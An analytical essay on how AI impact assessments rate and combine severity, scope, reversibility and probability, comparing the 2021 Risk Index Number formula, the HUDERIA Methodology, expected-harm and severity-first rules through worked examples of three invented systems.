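The 2021 proposal did have a formula. As *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* describes it, a team would rate the likelihood of forty possible harms in a preliminary analysis, the forerunner of COBRA. An automatic report would then give a Risk Index Number (RIN) for each harm *i* that the team had not ruled out:

$$\text{RIN}_i = \text{Severity Potential}_i + \text{Likelihood}_i$$

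$$\text{Severity Potential}_i = \text{Gravity Potential}_i + \text{Number of Affected Rights Holders}_i$$

| Component | Band | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity potential | Catastrophic harm | 4 |
| | Critical harm | 3 |
| | Serious harm | 2 |
| | Moderate or minor harm | 1 |
| Affected rights-holders | Over 1,000,000 | 2 |
| | 100,001–1,000,000 | 1.5 |
| | 10,001–100,000 | 1 |
| | 1–10,000 | 0.5 |
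| Likelihood | Very likely | 4 |
| | Likely | 3 |
| | Possible | 2 |
| | Unlikely | 1 |
| | Not applicable | 0 |

The possible totals run from 2.5 to 10, and the proposal divides them into four levels:

| Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIN ≤ 5 | 5.5 ≤ RIN ≤ 6 | 6.5 ≤ RIN ≤ 7.5 | RIN ≥ 8 |

Gravity potential refers to the most serious form the harm could take. "Catastrophic" covers loss of life, irreversible injury, loss of liberty, harm to the biosphere, ruin of the welfare of whole communities, and catastrophic harm to democratic society or the rule of law. A single death is therefore enough for a rating of 4. Critical harm is significant and enduring, and serious harm is temporary.

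Reversibility is not a term in the formula because the Turing Institute team left it to a later stage involving affected people. The formula would still partly reflect it, since the bands descend from irreversible to enduring to temporary harm.

The component scores are added, whereas the usual risk formula multiplies severity by probability. The team justifies this by saying that the steps are roughly logarithmic, so each one stands for a multiple of the step below. It gave the number of people half as much weight as gravity or likelihood.

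One of the proposal's illustrations contains an error. It labels a likely, serious harm from a system affecting 1 to 10,000 people "high risk", but the formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. The companion illustration, a possible catastrophic harm from the same system, scores 6.5 and is correctly labelled high.

Unless the team can claim "with certainty" that a harm does not apply, its likelihood score is at least 1. A harm that could kill therefore never scores below 5.5 and is never rated low risk. If the system affects more than a million people, such a harm scores at least 7, which is high. The highest RIN sets the recommended effort for the whole system, so many trivial harms cannot dilute one grave harm. If severity and likelihood were multiplied instead of added, on two five-point scales, a catastrophic but very unlikely harm would score 5 × 1 = 5, below a middling but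 fairly likely harm at 3 × 4 = 12.

The count of people is more of a problem. It comes from one question, which is worded much like A.3.2 and assumes that the project succeeds. The same figure then goes into the RIN for every harm. A research model with a hundred users would probably get 0.5, so an unlikely fatal misuse of it would come out as moderate even if it could start a pandemic.

The proposal used the RIN only in the preliminary stage, to decide how much further work a system needed. In the full impact assessment that followed, the team would set priorities by severity and leave probability out or treat it as secondary, in line with UN guidance. The Council of Europe dropped the formula and this difference between the stages. Under the adopted Methodology, the assessor rates probability alongside the other variables in both stages.

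### A million deaths and a billion

Under the 2021 bands, any death got the maximum score for gravity, and any number of people above 1,000,000 got the maximum for scope. A disaster that killed everyone in Brussels would therefore have had the same RIN as an equally likely one that killed everyone on Earth.

The cap on scope scores can lower a hazard's risk level. If the bands had continued to add half a point for each tenfold increase, a hazard to more than a billion people would get 3.5 for scope. If that hazard were rated unlikely, its total would be 8.5, which is very high, instead of 7. At the very high level, the proposal has the team expressly consider whether the risk is unacceptable because no one can reduce it far enough.

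The adopted text sets no bands for scope, which helps here because an assessor can write "eight billion". But a team that builds its own scale will probably start from the examples in the COBRA Resources, where a health insurer with about 1.2 million policy holders is "large" and the identity platform with over 50 million users is "very large". If those examples become bands, a hazard affecting a mid-sized country would get the same scope rating as one affecting all of humanity.

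Scale measures how bad the harm is for those who suffer it, and death already receives the worst rating, so only scope can distinguish one death from a billion.

The difference between a million deaths and a billion matters when the harm is unlikely. A developer who expects a million deaths will not release the model, but one who thinks them unlikely has to decide how small a probability is small enough, and the answer depends on the number of deaths. A one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, and the same chance of killing a billion amounts to 100,000. A developer who treats any death toll above a million as equivalent to a million will accept both risks on the same terms.

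Human extinction is also difficult to rate. The Council of Europe includes future affected persons under scope, which covers people born after a disaster who live with its effects, but probably not people who would never be born. The United Nations guide defines an adverse impact as one that removes or reduces an individual's ability to enjoy human rights, and someone who never exists has no such ability to lose. On this reading, the death of everyone alive is about twice as bad as the death of half of them. Some philosophers think it is far worse than that because it also prevents every later generation from existing, while others think this harms no additional person. An assessor who counts affected persons adopts the second view without having considered the question. The guidance on combining ratings for democracy and the rule of law leaves some room for the first view, since it mentions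 long-lasting effects on "society in general", which surely include the end of a society.

### What restoration means for the dead, and for a constitution

Nobody can restore a dead person to their earlier situation or to an equivalent one. The United Nations counts financial compensation only so far as it can restore the people harmed. Payments to a widow may help to restore her, since she is also affected, but they don't change the rating for her husband's death. Reversibility is therefore always at its worst for the dead, whether one person dies or a billion, so the variable separates deaths from lesser harms but doesn't distinguish between death tolls.

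A reversibility rating could add information about survivors, whose recovery depends on how much of their society is left. After an accident that kills fifty people, hospitals treat the injured, courts assign blame and neighbours look after the orphans. If an accident kills half the population, there may be no working hospitals or courts, and no neighbours to help. The United Nations observes that harms of greater scale or scope are often harder to remedy. An assessor can rate reversibility separately for survivors because its definition concerns the effort needed to overcome the harm.

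Reversibility is harder to judge for a constitution, because the definition refers to restoring persons. Suppose a government uses AI agents to rule for six years without parliament or independent judges, and then falls. Parliament could quickly re-enact the old constitution. Citizens would regain the right to vote, but not the elections they had missed, and people convicted by obedient courts would not get back their years in prison. Experienced judges would have retired, and officials would have learned to wait for instructions. The restored system would be legally equivalent to the old one, but people who had lived under both would notice the difference.

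A person-by-person rating also leaves out the role of courts in helping people recover from other harms. In its commentary on Principle 26, the United Nations says that effective judicial mechanisms are at the core of access to remedy and that their effectiveness depends on impartiality and integrity. If an AI system weakens the courts, wrongful dismissals, data breaches and unlawful arrests become harder to reverse, even when they have nothing to do with AI. An assessor who rates the damage to the courts as one moderately reversible impact among many misses this effect. It would be more accurate to lower the reversibility ratings of the other impacts as well. HUDERIA does have the team map how impacts depend on one another, but only at the mitigation stage.

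Principle 24's concern with delay suits institutional harms better than a single reversibility rating does. If a ministry replaced its caseworkers with AI agents, it could rehire most of them within the first year. After ten years, many would have retired and nobody would have trained their successors, so a rating of "reversible" from the first year would be out of date. A more useful entry would give the date after which reversal is no longer practical.

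Another gap in the definition particularly affects frontier developers. It covers whether harm to people can be reversed, but not whether a developer can reverse its own decision to release a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot recall the copies. Two models with the same abilities could have identical ratings under all four variables even though the company could switch off only one of them after a mistake. An assessor who thought of this difference might reflect it in the probability rating.

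### Hazards that nobody has studied

Probability is the hardest of the four to rate for most catastrophic hazards, because they have never happened and there is no record of how often they occur. The Council of Europe generally bases the probability rating on the amount, kind and quality of information that points to the harm happening.

Taken literally, this wording ties a high rating to plentiful evidence that the harm is coming, so an assessor without such evidence would give a low rating. But a developer may lack evidence either because it tested the model thoroughly and found nothing or because it never tested. The wording does not distinguish the two, so a developer who skipped the tests would get the same low rating as a careful one, at less expense. This is a serious flaw because the first round of ratings informs triage, when a team may set aside impacts it considers unlikely.

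Read more generously, the passage may mean only that an assessor should base the rating on good information and not on a hunch, and the Council of Europe does mention expert insight and contextual understanding alongside data. Question B.2.1 also treats a lack of precedent as a heightened risk factor, so an assessor who followed it would raise the probability rating of an unfamiliar system. The same edition therefore gives an assessor a reason to rate an unstudied hazard higher and a sentence that would justify rating it lower. A conscientious team would investigate the conflict, but a team in a hurry could cite the sentence to support the lower rating.

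The 2021 proposal also had no "unknown" rating, and its lowest likelihood band covered everything from low to highly improbable. But if a harm came out as moderate or high even though the team had rated it unlikely, the proposal told the team to confirm the low probability with experts and stakeholders. It based this on the precautionary principle, under which reasonable grounds for concern justify protection even when the science is uncertain.

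HUDERIA users are free to adopt the same check. They could also record a range and explain its width. "Between one in a hundred and one in a million; no one has tested whether the model can plan a synthesis" is a poor estimate, but it is useful because it shows which test to run next. If the team writes "unlikely" instead, the next reader cannot tell that the test is missing.

### Combining the ratings, and whether users can put severity first

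The Council of Europe gives one piece of advice on combining the variables. For human rights, a method may consider effects with low scope but high gravity for each affected person, and effects with high scope but low gravity for each. For democracy and the rule of law, it may consider high scope and long-lasting effects. The human rights part includes neither reversibility nor the combination that defines a catastrophe, high scope with high gravity.

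The omission is probably innocent. A crude method can miss the two mixed cases. For example, multiplying low scope by high gravity gives a middling result for a system that drives a few people to suicide. The drafters presumably thought no method could miss a harm that is both grave and widespread, and they were right as far as detection goes.

The simplest way to follow the advice is to give the top rating to any harm that is high on either variable, which is close to the United Nations position that one characteristic can be enough to make an impact severe. This rule catches the mixed cases, but it rates a harm that is high on both variables no higher than a harm that is high on one. A flaw that could kill three hospital patients would get the same rating as a capability that could help kill three hundred million people. Both deserve attention, but the rating would not help the developer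 decide how to divide its staff between them.

A defender of HUDERIA can answer most of these criticisms by pointing out that it leaves these choices open. It does not require users to cap scope, multiply ratings or treat unstudied hazards as unlikely. Its note on severity refers them to the UN Guiding Principles, which put severity first. A developer could follow HUDERIA and still adopt a one-line rule giving the fullest assessment to any hazard that might kill more than a thousand people, whatever its probability.

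The reply is right as far as it goes, and leaving the formula open is better than fixing one with the wrong numbers in it. But a company that multiplied severity by probability on five-point scales, scored its pandemic hazard at 5 and its customer complaints at 12, and worked on the complaints would also be following HUDERIA. An outside reviewer could not use the text to show that the company had made a mistake. Many teams would multiply by default, because that is the standard formula in other kinds of risk management, so the freedom to put severity first will mostly benefit teams that already intended to.

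Leaving the choice of rating rule open also prevents comparison. If one developer rates its model "high" by a severity-first rule and another rates a similar model "moderate" by multiplication, a regulator learns very little about the models, because the ratings mostly reflect the different rules.

There is also a good objection to putting severity first. The rule comes from work on business harms such as forced labour in a supply chain, where the severe impacts are few enough for a company to list. With a frontier model, an imaginative assessor can link almost any ability to mass death in a few steps. If severity alone sets the order, the list will be full of disasters and the developer will have no way to choose among them. The 2021 proposal was open to the same problem, because its worst-case rule could give a 4 to nearly every harm a general-purpose model might cause.

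The United Nations guide suggests a solution, since it allows probability to help set the order of work in some circumstances while severity stays dominant. A developer could use severity to decide which hazards it must work on, and probability to order hazards of similar severity. It would also need a condition for adding a hazard to the list, and the proposal's "reasonable grounds for concern" would be suitable. Test results showing that a model can correct a novice's mistakes in growing a virus would meet that condition. A scenario in which the model persuades a general to start a war would need some evidence for at least one of its steps before the developer did substantial work on it.

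## Three systems rated side by side

The Council of Europe lets HUDERIA users combine the ratings however they like, so two teams can give the same systems the same ratings and still rank them differently. Three invented systems show how much the choice matters. System A decides whether 1.2 million people qualify for a state benefit. System B is a persuasive chatbot that a campaign uses in a national election with 50 million voters. System C is a frontier model that could help someone disable essential infrastructure or start an epidemic.

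All the inputs below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for real systems. A reader who disagrees with a number can replace it and redo the calculations.

### The ratings and the reasons for them

Suppose System A wrongly refuses 2 per cent of its claimants each year, or 24,000 people, beyond the mistakes officials would have made. The scale is critical, because most of them have little else to live on and some will fall into lasting debt or lose their homes. The harm is mostly reversible, since the agency can pay arrears after an appeal, though it cannot restore a lost tenancy. The probability is close to 1, because no system that decides 1.2 million cases gets them all right.

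System B needs two entries. The first covers harm to individual voters. The chatbot talks to 10 million people, who hear one-sided arguments and change their minds a little. This harm is minor in scale and almost certain to happen. It is reversible because most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, as the persuasion experiments described earlier found.

In the second entry, the harm is to the election, because the chatbot changes who wins. The scale is critical, since the resulting government can pass laws and appoint judges. The scope is all 50 million voters, including the 40 million who never used the chatbot, because none of them gets a fair election. The harm is partly reversible, since the country will vote again in a few years, though some of the government's decisions will last. A probability of 1 in 20 in the election year seems reasonable, since most elections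 are not close enough for one chatbot to decide them.

For System C, the harm is an epidemic that kills 10 million people, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. The scale is catastrophic and the deaths are irreversible. The probability is the least reliable of all the inputs. An attack on a power grid would need a separate entry with its own probability and death toll. The sums below leave it out, so C's rank in each ordering reflects only the epidemic.

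| System and harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrongful refusals | Critical | 24,000 people | Mostly reversible | Almost certain |
| B: voters persuaded | Minor | 10 million people | Reversible | Almost certain |
| B: election result changed | Critical | 50 million people | Partly reversible | 1 in 20 |
| C: epidemic | Catastrophic | 10 million deaths | Irreversible | 1 in 1,000 |

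### The Risk Index Number

The 2021 formula adds points for gravity, the number of people the system affects and likelihood. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* describes its likelihood bands only in words, so the calculation also needs assumed probabilities. Here "unlikely" (1 point) means a probability below 1 in 100, "possible" (2 points) means 1 in 100 to 1 in 3, "likely" (3 points) means above 1 in 3, and "very likely" (4 points) means almost certain. Assuming that C is on general sale, each system affects more than a million people if it succeeds, so each gets the maximum of 2 points for people affected.

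| System and harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | RIN | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrongful refusals | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | Very high |
| B: voters persuaded | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | High |
| B: election result changed | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | High |
| C: epidemic | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |

The benefits system comes first, and an epidemic that kills 10 million people gets the same score as 10 million slightly altered opinions.

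This odd result comes from the gravity scale, which stops at one death, and not from adding the scores. If each point stands for roughly a tenfold step, A's three-point lead over C in likelihood is about right, since near-certainty is a thousand times a 1 in 1,000 chance. But C leads in gravity by only one point, even though 10 million deaths are far more than ten times as bad as 24,000 wrongful refusals.

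The index also barely changes with C's probability. At any probability below 1 in 100, C scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, it scores 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, which puts it above B but below A. If a developer's safety work reduced the probability of the epidemic from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, C's score would fall by one point.

### Expected harm

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, discuss several ways to read the Act's definition of risk as a "combination" of probability and severity. The most familiar is expected harm, in which the assessor multiplies the probability of each event by its severity and adds up the results:

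$$\text{Expected harm} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

Here *P(E)* is the probability of an event and *s(E)* is the loss if it happens. All losses must be in one unit. Analysts often use money, but Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, concluded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do, as when EU judges ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data had been unlawfully transferred outside the EU, but it is much harder to put a monetary value on an election.

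Deaths are the natural unit here because of System C, so the other harms need converting into fractions of a death. Suppose an average death costs 40 years of life, or 14,600 days. The assumed conversions are:

- A wrongful refusal counts as 1/100 of a death, or about 146 days of life.
- A slightly altered opinion counts as 1/1,000,000 of a death, or about 21 minutes.
- Losing a fair election counts as 1/1,000 of a death for each voter, or about two weeks.

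The expected harm in a year, measured in deaths or their equivalent, is then:

- A: 24,000 × 1/100 × 1 = **240**
- B, voters: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1 = **10**
- B, election: 50,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = **2,500**
- C: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = **10,000**

C now ranks first, then B's election harm, then A. The order depends on C's probability, as the table shows. A stays at 240 and B's election harm at 2,500 throughout.

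| C's probability in a year | C's expected deaths | Order by expected harm | C's RIN | Order by RIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | C, B, A | 8 | A, C, B |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | C, B, A | 8 | A, C, B |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | C, B, A | 7 | A, then B and C level |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | B, C, A | 7 | A, then B and C level |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | B, A, C | 7 | A, then B and C level |

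C ranks below B if its probability is under 2,500 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 4,000, and below A if it is under 240 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 1 in 42,000. Nobody can tell from evidence whether the true probability for such a model is 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 42,000, yet the model is the assessor's first concern above that range and the last below it.

System C, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million people, ranks below system A, which a benefits office uses. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk, because an extremely severe harm can look minor if it is improbable enough. The ranking is not obviously a mistake, since A hurts 24,000 people every year while C would probably hurt nobody for centuries, and money spent on fixing A would do visible good.

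One argument against relying on the average is that C would cause either no epidemic deaths in a year or 10 million, never the average of 100. A society can plan for 24,000 wrongful refusals a year by hiring appeal officers, but 10 million deaths could overwhelm the hospitals and governments that would have to respond. C's average is also only as accurate as the guess it is based on, whereas A's error rate comes from checking files, so an assessor who gets A's rate wrong by a factor of ten will soon find out.

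The conversion rates matter as much as the probabilities. With C at 1 in 1,000, B's election harm would equal C's expected harm if each voter's loss counted as 1/250 of a death, or about two months of life instead of two weeks. No measurement can settle which rate is correct. The Turing Institute team argued in its 2021 proposal that human rights risks cannot be reduced to a quantified cost-benefit analysis, and System B shows why one might agree.

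### Severity first

The severity-first rule used here ranks irreversible harms above all others. Within each group, it ranks harms by gravity, then by the number of people affected, and uses probability only to break ties. C ranks first because its deaths are the only irreversible harm in the ratings. A's refusals and B's election harm are both critical, but B affects more people, so B ranks second and A third. This order holds at every probability in the table above, and would hold at one in a billion.

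Under the rule, nobody can overlook C by calling an epidemic unlikely. But any irreversible harm also outranks any reversible one, so a surgical robot that kills one patient in ten years would rank above a benefits system that wrongly refuses 24,000 people every year. That ranking is hard to defend as a way of dividing a regulator's time.

The rule also copes badly with the worst harms to democracy. Suppose an assessor concludes that the winner of B's election would never allow another fair vote. The harm is then irreversible and, in the 2021 proposal's terms, catastrophic, like C's. The rule then ranks the two by the number of people affected, so 50 million voters who lose their democracy rank above 10 million people who lose their lives. An assessor could avoid this by ranking deaths above other catastrophic harms, but would then have to compare lives with votes, which a severity-first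 rule seemed to make unnecessary.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks on one severity scale. Its top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, and global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule ("lock-in"). The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm and that lock-in might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths. That would be a hundredfold correction, much larger than the one needed to put B on a par with C.

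Gasiola and colleagues describe a milder severity-first approach, in which a regulator sets a severity threshold and estimates probability only for the systems that pass it. With a threshold of "critical", A, C and B's election harm would all pass. A regulator who started with probability and dropped everything below 1 in 100 a year would keep A and B but discard C before anyone had studied what it could do.

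They think the AI Act implies a severity-first approach, combined with a weighing of benefits and costs. They also cite the HUDERIA Methodology as support for treating probability as secondary, but that is a generous reading, since the text gives precedence to neither severity nor probability.

### What the democracy dimension adds to System B

An assessor who considered only the voters who used the chatbot would record an expected harm of 10 for B. Including the harm to the election raises the figure to about 2,500. Even if the chatbot reached all 50 million voters, the harm to them as individuals would come to 50, so the assessor has to recognize that the election itself is at stake.

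| Combining rule | Order if B harms only individual voters | Order if B also harms the election |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Index Number | A, then B and C level | A, then B and C level |
| Expected harm | C, A, B | C, B, A |
| Severity first | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Counting the election harm moves B from last place to second under expected harm and severity-first. It changes nothing under the RIN, because the election harm gains two points for gravity and loses two for likelihood. Assessing harm to democracy therefore helps rank the systems only if the rule for combining scores reflects it. A team that recorded the election harm and then applied the 2021 formula would report the same score as a team that had never thought of it, though a reader of the full entry would still learn more.

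An assessor who considered only rights could reach the same 2,500 through each voter's right to free elections, but would have to count the 40 million people who never used the chatbot.

The 2,500 is also the figure most open to abuse, because it depends on how much a fair election is worth. A campaign that expects to lose to a rival with a better chatbot has an incentive to set that value high. The rating is more useful if the assessor publishes the three factors (50 million voters, two weeks of life each, a 1 in 20 chance) with the result, so that readers can challenge any they doubt.

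### How the choice of rule can serve an assessor

The ministry that runs System A would look best under expected harm or severity-first, both of which rank A last when the election harm is included. C's developer would prefer the RIN, which does not rank C first at any probability in the table, or expected harm calculated with a very low probability. Under HUDERIA, either could choose its ranking rule after seeing the results.

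Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "risk hacking", and trace it to the choice of probability as well as the choice of rule. Probability depends on the event the assessor considers. If C handles a billion conversations a day, or 365 billion a year, a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year is about 1 in 365 trillion for each conversation, which sounds negligible. Over 20 years, the probability is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 1 in 50. On the bands used above, that moves C from "unlikely" to "possible" and its RIN from 7 to 8. The Council of Europe does not fix a period for the probability rating, so an assessor could use any of the three figures.

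How a method treats missing evidence matters even more. Gasiola and colleagues contrast a frequentist, who may give a probability of 0 to an event absent from the data, with a Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate and never reaches 0. For System C, the frequentist's expected harm is 10,000,000 × 0 = 0. A crude Bayesian method, Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every probability as equally plausible. After three years without an epidemic, it gives a probability of (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 1 in 5, and an expected 2 million deaths a year. Neither answer is sensible, but the frequentist one is more dangerous because it rewards a company for collecting less data.

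Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring probability estimates under several interpretations. The same approach would suit combining rules. Calculating the results for three systems under three rules takes about an hour, and readers who see all the results can tell which conclusions hold under every rule and which depend on the choice of rule.

### Two careful assessors

Two honest assessors, one hopeful and one worried, could also rate the same three systems very differently, each with a defensible reason for every input. The hopeful assessor might think that appeals will quickly correct A's mistakes, that B's rivals will have chatbots too, and that health services would contain an outbreak. The worried assessor might think that refusals drive some claimants to suicide, that the election is very close, and that C's safeguards will fail.

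| | Hopeful assessor | Worried assessor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: expected harm | 12,000 × 1/1,000 = 12 | 48,000 × 1/50 = 960 | 80 |
| B: expected harm (election) | 50,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/200 = 25 | 50,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/5 = 10,000 | 400 |
| C: expected harm | 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 | 50,000,000 × 1/100 = 500,000 | 50,000 |
| A: RIN | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 | |
| B: RIN (election) | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | |
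| C: RIN | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | |

The hopeful assessor ranks C last by expected harm and the worried one ranks it first, and their figures for C differ by a factor of 50,000. Both assessors rank the systems in the same order (A, C, B) by the RIN, and their scores for C are one point apart. Both rank C first under severity-first. The RIN and severity-first produce more agreement because they ignore most of what the assessors disagree about.

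### What studies of agreement have found

Several research teams have measured how much people agree when they rate the impacts of AI, though none of the studies below tested HUDERIA's ratings. Agreement ranged from almost none to a great deal, depending largely on how much the researchers had decided before the rating began.

The weakest agreement comes from *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps software developers foresee harms. In the study, 42 people imagined what could go wrong with four AI features, such as an email summariser and a maths tutor. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI then judged these harms, three raters to each, stating on a four-point scale how far they agreed that the harm was likely and that it would be severe. Weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.14 for likelihood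 and 0.09 for severity. The raters were not specialists in fields such as education, which may explain part of the result. But people with general expertise in responsible AI are roughly the people who would carry out many HUDERIA assessments.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports poor agreement even among specialists. Three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items and close to 0 when most of it comes from the raters. For a single rater it was 0.161 for the likelihood of harm and 0.186 for severity, where values below 0.40 count as poor. Averaging the three experts' scores raised the figures to 0.366 and 0.406, so a HUDERIA team would probably gain by having several people rate each impact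 separately before they discuss it. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. This disagreement was systematic because they worked from different clinical frameworks, so more training on the scale would not remove it.

Agreement was much higher in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), where five people rated each benefit, risk and mitigation from 15 workshops. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters put the items in the same order, ranged from 0.69 to 0.85. But W measures only agreement about order. If one assessor rated every impact two points higher than another, W would still be 1, even though one might report severe risks and the other minor ones.

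The highest agreement, 92.5 per cent, comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security study of a system that lets AI agents make payments. Eight participants from universities and industry practised on two examples, then each rated a set of threats by filling in 21 specific technical factors for each one. The system's design was fixed in advance, and the researchers calculated each threat's severity level from the answers instead of asking participants to choose it. The calculated level matched an earlier rater's in 111 of 120 cases.

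A HUDERIA team could borrow that method for parts of System C, such as whether an attacker needs special access or whether the model can finish an attack unaided. It would be harder to apply to System B's effect on an election, because there is no comparable agreed list of factors that make an election unfair.

Even a large group of experts is still very uncertain about the probability of the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of severity for the five years to late 2030. The experts then saw each other's ratings and reasons before revising their own. The average probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21 per cent if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and 12 per cent if they added practical, cost-effective ones. Spread evenly over five years, 21 per cent is about 1 in 22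 a year, near the top of the range tried for System C.

That figure cannot simply replace C's 1 in 1,000, because a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also count as catastrophic. The experts were AI risk specialists, who may be more worried than most, and they rated only the risks they knew. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but their threshold was about 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts gave similar overall severity scores but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

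Their averages also hide the difference between a hazard like B and one like C. On the five-point severity scale, false information scored 3.44 and weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49, but the probability of a catastrophic outcome was 12.8 per cent for the first and 21 per cent for the second. An assessor who reported only average severity would present the two as almost the same risk.

A stricter rating guide would make HUDERIA assessments more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If eight people applied the 2021 formula to System C using a fixed table of bands, most would arrive at 7 and the study would show excellent agreement, even if some expected ten deaths a year and others half a million.

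## Deciding what to do about a rated risk

At the end of COBRA, the team must use its first set of ratings to decide what happens to the system. The Council of Europe intends this step, called triage, to spare low-risk systems a full assessment and to have the team decide early whether the system should be built or deployed at all.

### Triage

The team can end the assessment if the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or if the impacts it has found are "insignificant or unlikely". The assessment also ends if the team abandons the system because its use would be incompatible with respect for all three. If the team has found serious potential impacts, further work, including stakeholder engagement, "may be justified". The Council of Europe lets the team decide how much of that work to do, and the team may use thresholds, scenarios or any other approach that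 suits its industry and national law.

The word "or" in "insignificant or unlikely" makes the guidance ambiguous for catastrophic hazards. Faced with a grave but improbable harm, a team may stop because the harm is unlikely or carry on because its potential impact is serious. The guidance doesn't settle which description takes precedence, and stopping takes less work. A team could close the gap by stopping only when the impacts are insignificant, or when they are both unlikely and reversible.

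A frontier model on general sale would probably not leave the process this way. Its impacts on privacy and jobs, for example, are both likely and significant, which keeps the whole system under assessment. The team may still stop assessing the catastrophic hazard, because it decides how much further work each impact deserves and may spend its time on the likely ones.

The early exit is more dangerous for a specialised system with few everyday effects. Suppose a laboratory builds a model that designs proteins, and a hundred researchers use it. It handles no personal data and threatens nobody's job. The one grave hazard is that someone uses it to make a toxin, and the team puts the chance of that at 1 in 10,000 each year. Every impact the team has found is insignificant or unlikely, so it may end the assessment. Under the 2021 formula, a harm that could kill never counted as low risk, so the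 same team would have found it harder to stop.

A team that stops before writing a mitigation plan may also have no plan for monitoring or reassessing the risk, because those plans are part of the mitigation plan.

A team can abandon the system over any hazard, but the Council of Europe gives no criteria for "incompatible". Its working group had wanted something firmer. According to *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, the group's brief called for an approach based on the precautionary principle that would identify uses whose high risks could not be mitigated and which therefore required pre-emptive measures. The adopted Methodology leaves that judgement to the team.

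### The zero questions

To help a team decide whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, the Council of Europe offers six "zero questions". They cover:

- whether AI suits the problem or existing methods would do better, including any "marginal risk" that AI adds
- how far the system will meet the deployer's needs
- whether its impacts will be fair across the groups it affects
- whether good enough data exist
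- whether the team has the staff and resources to mitigate the risks
- where people might use the system, and how they might misuse it, including outside its intended purpose

Only the question on misuse would lead a team to think about an attacker. Marginal risk is also useful, but it depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose each new model makes a deliberate epidemic 1.5 times as likely as the model before it did. Every developer can truthfully report a modest increase over what is already on the market, but after five models a deliberate epidemic is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely as it was at the start. A developer could avoid this by always using the same baseline, such as what a novice could do with textbooks and a search engine.

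Weighing benefits against risks is unreliable for a hazard like System C's. At a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, the epidemic would cause 10,000 expected deaths annually. If the same model saves 15,000 lives a year by speeding up drug research, its estimated benefits outweigh its estimated risks. But the 15,000 is a forecast by a company that wants to sell the model, and if the true probability of an epidemic is 1 in 100, the expected deaths rise to 100,000 a year. People who gain nothing from the model also bear the risk. The fairness question covers differences between groups, so a hazard that threatened everybody equally could pass it.

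Incompatibility with human rights is a separate test, so a team could reject a system even if it expected more benefit than harm. It is hard to say when a small chance of mass death makes a system incompatible with human rights, since societies accept some risk of disaster from dams and chemical plants.

Triage is also an awkward time for such a large decision because the team has only its first, rough ratings. The Council of Europe notes that the team can revisit the zero questions later, during mitigation planning.

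### Who speaks for everyone

If the team continues, it can choose to run the stakeholder engagement process, which has five steps:

1. In the stakeholder analysis, the team identifies the groups that may affect the system or that it may affect, and compares their interests, vulnerabilities and advantages.
2. In the positionality reflection, team members consider how their own backgrounds and their institution limit what they can see, and whose views are missing.
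3. The team sets objectives for the engagement.
4. It chooses methods that suit the participants' needs and its own time and resources.
5. It carries out the engagement and documents it.

Under the 2021 proposal, rights-holders would have helped the team assess how severe the harms were, design the mitigation plan and revisit earlier work. In the adopted version, they contribute to mitigation planning "if and as appropriate".

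The Council of Europe suggests including in the analysis people at disproportionate risk, particularly vulnerable people, and people with little influence over how the system works. These criteria suit a system that decides welfare benefits, but if the hazard is an epidemic, everyone is at risk and almost nobody has any influence over the model's design. A team could still start with the people most likely to die, such as old people and those who live far from a hospital. They could tell the developer little about the harm itself, since the developer can already assume they don't want to die.

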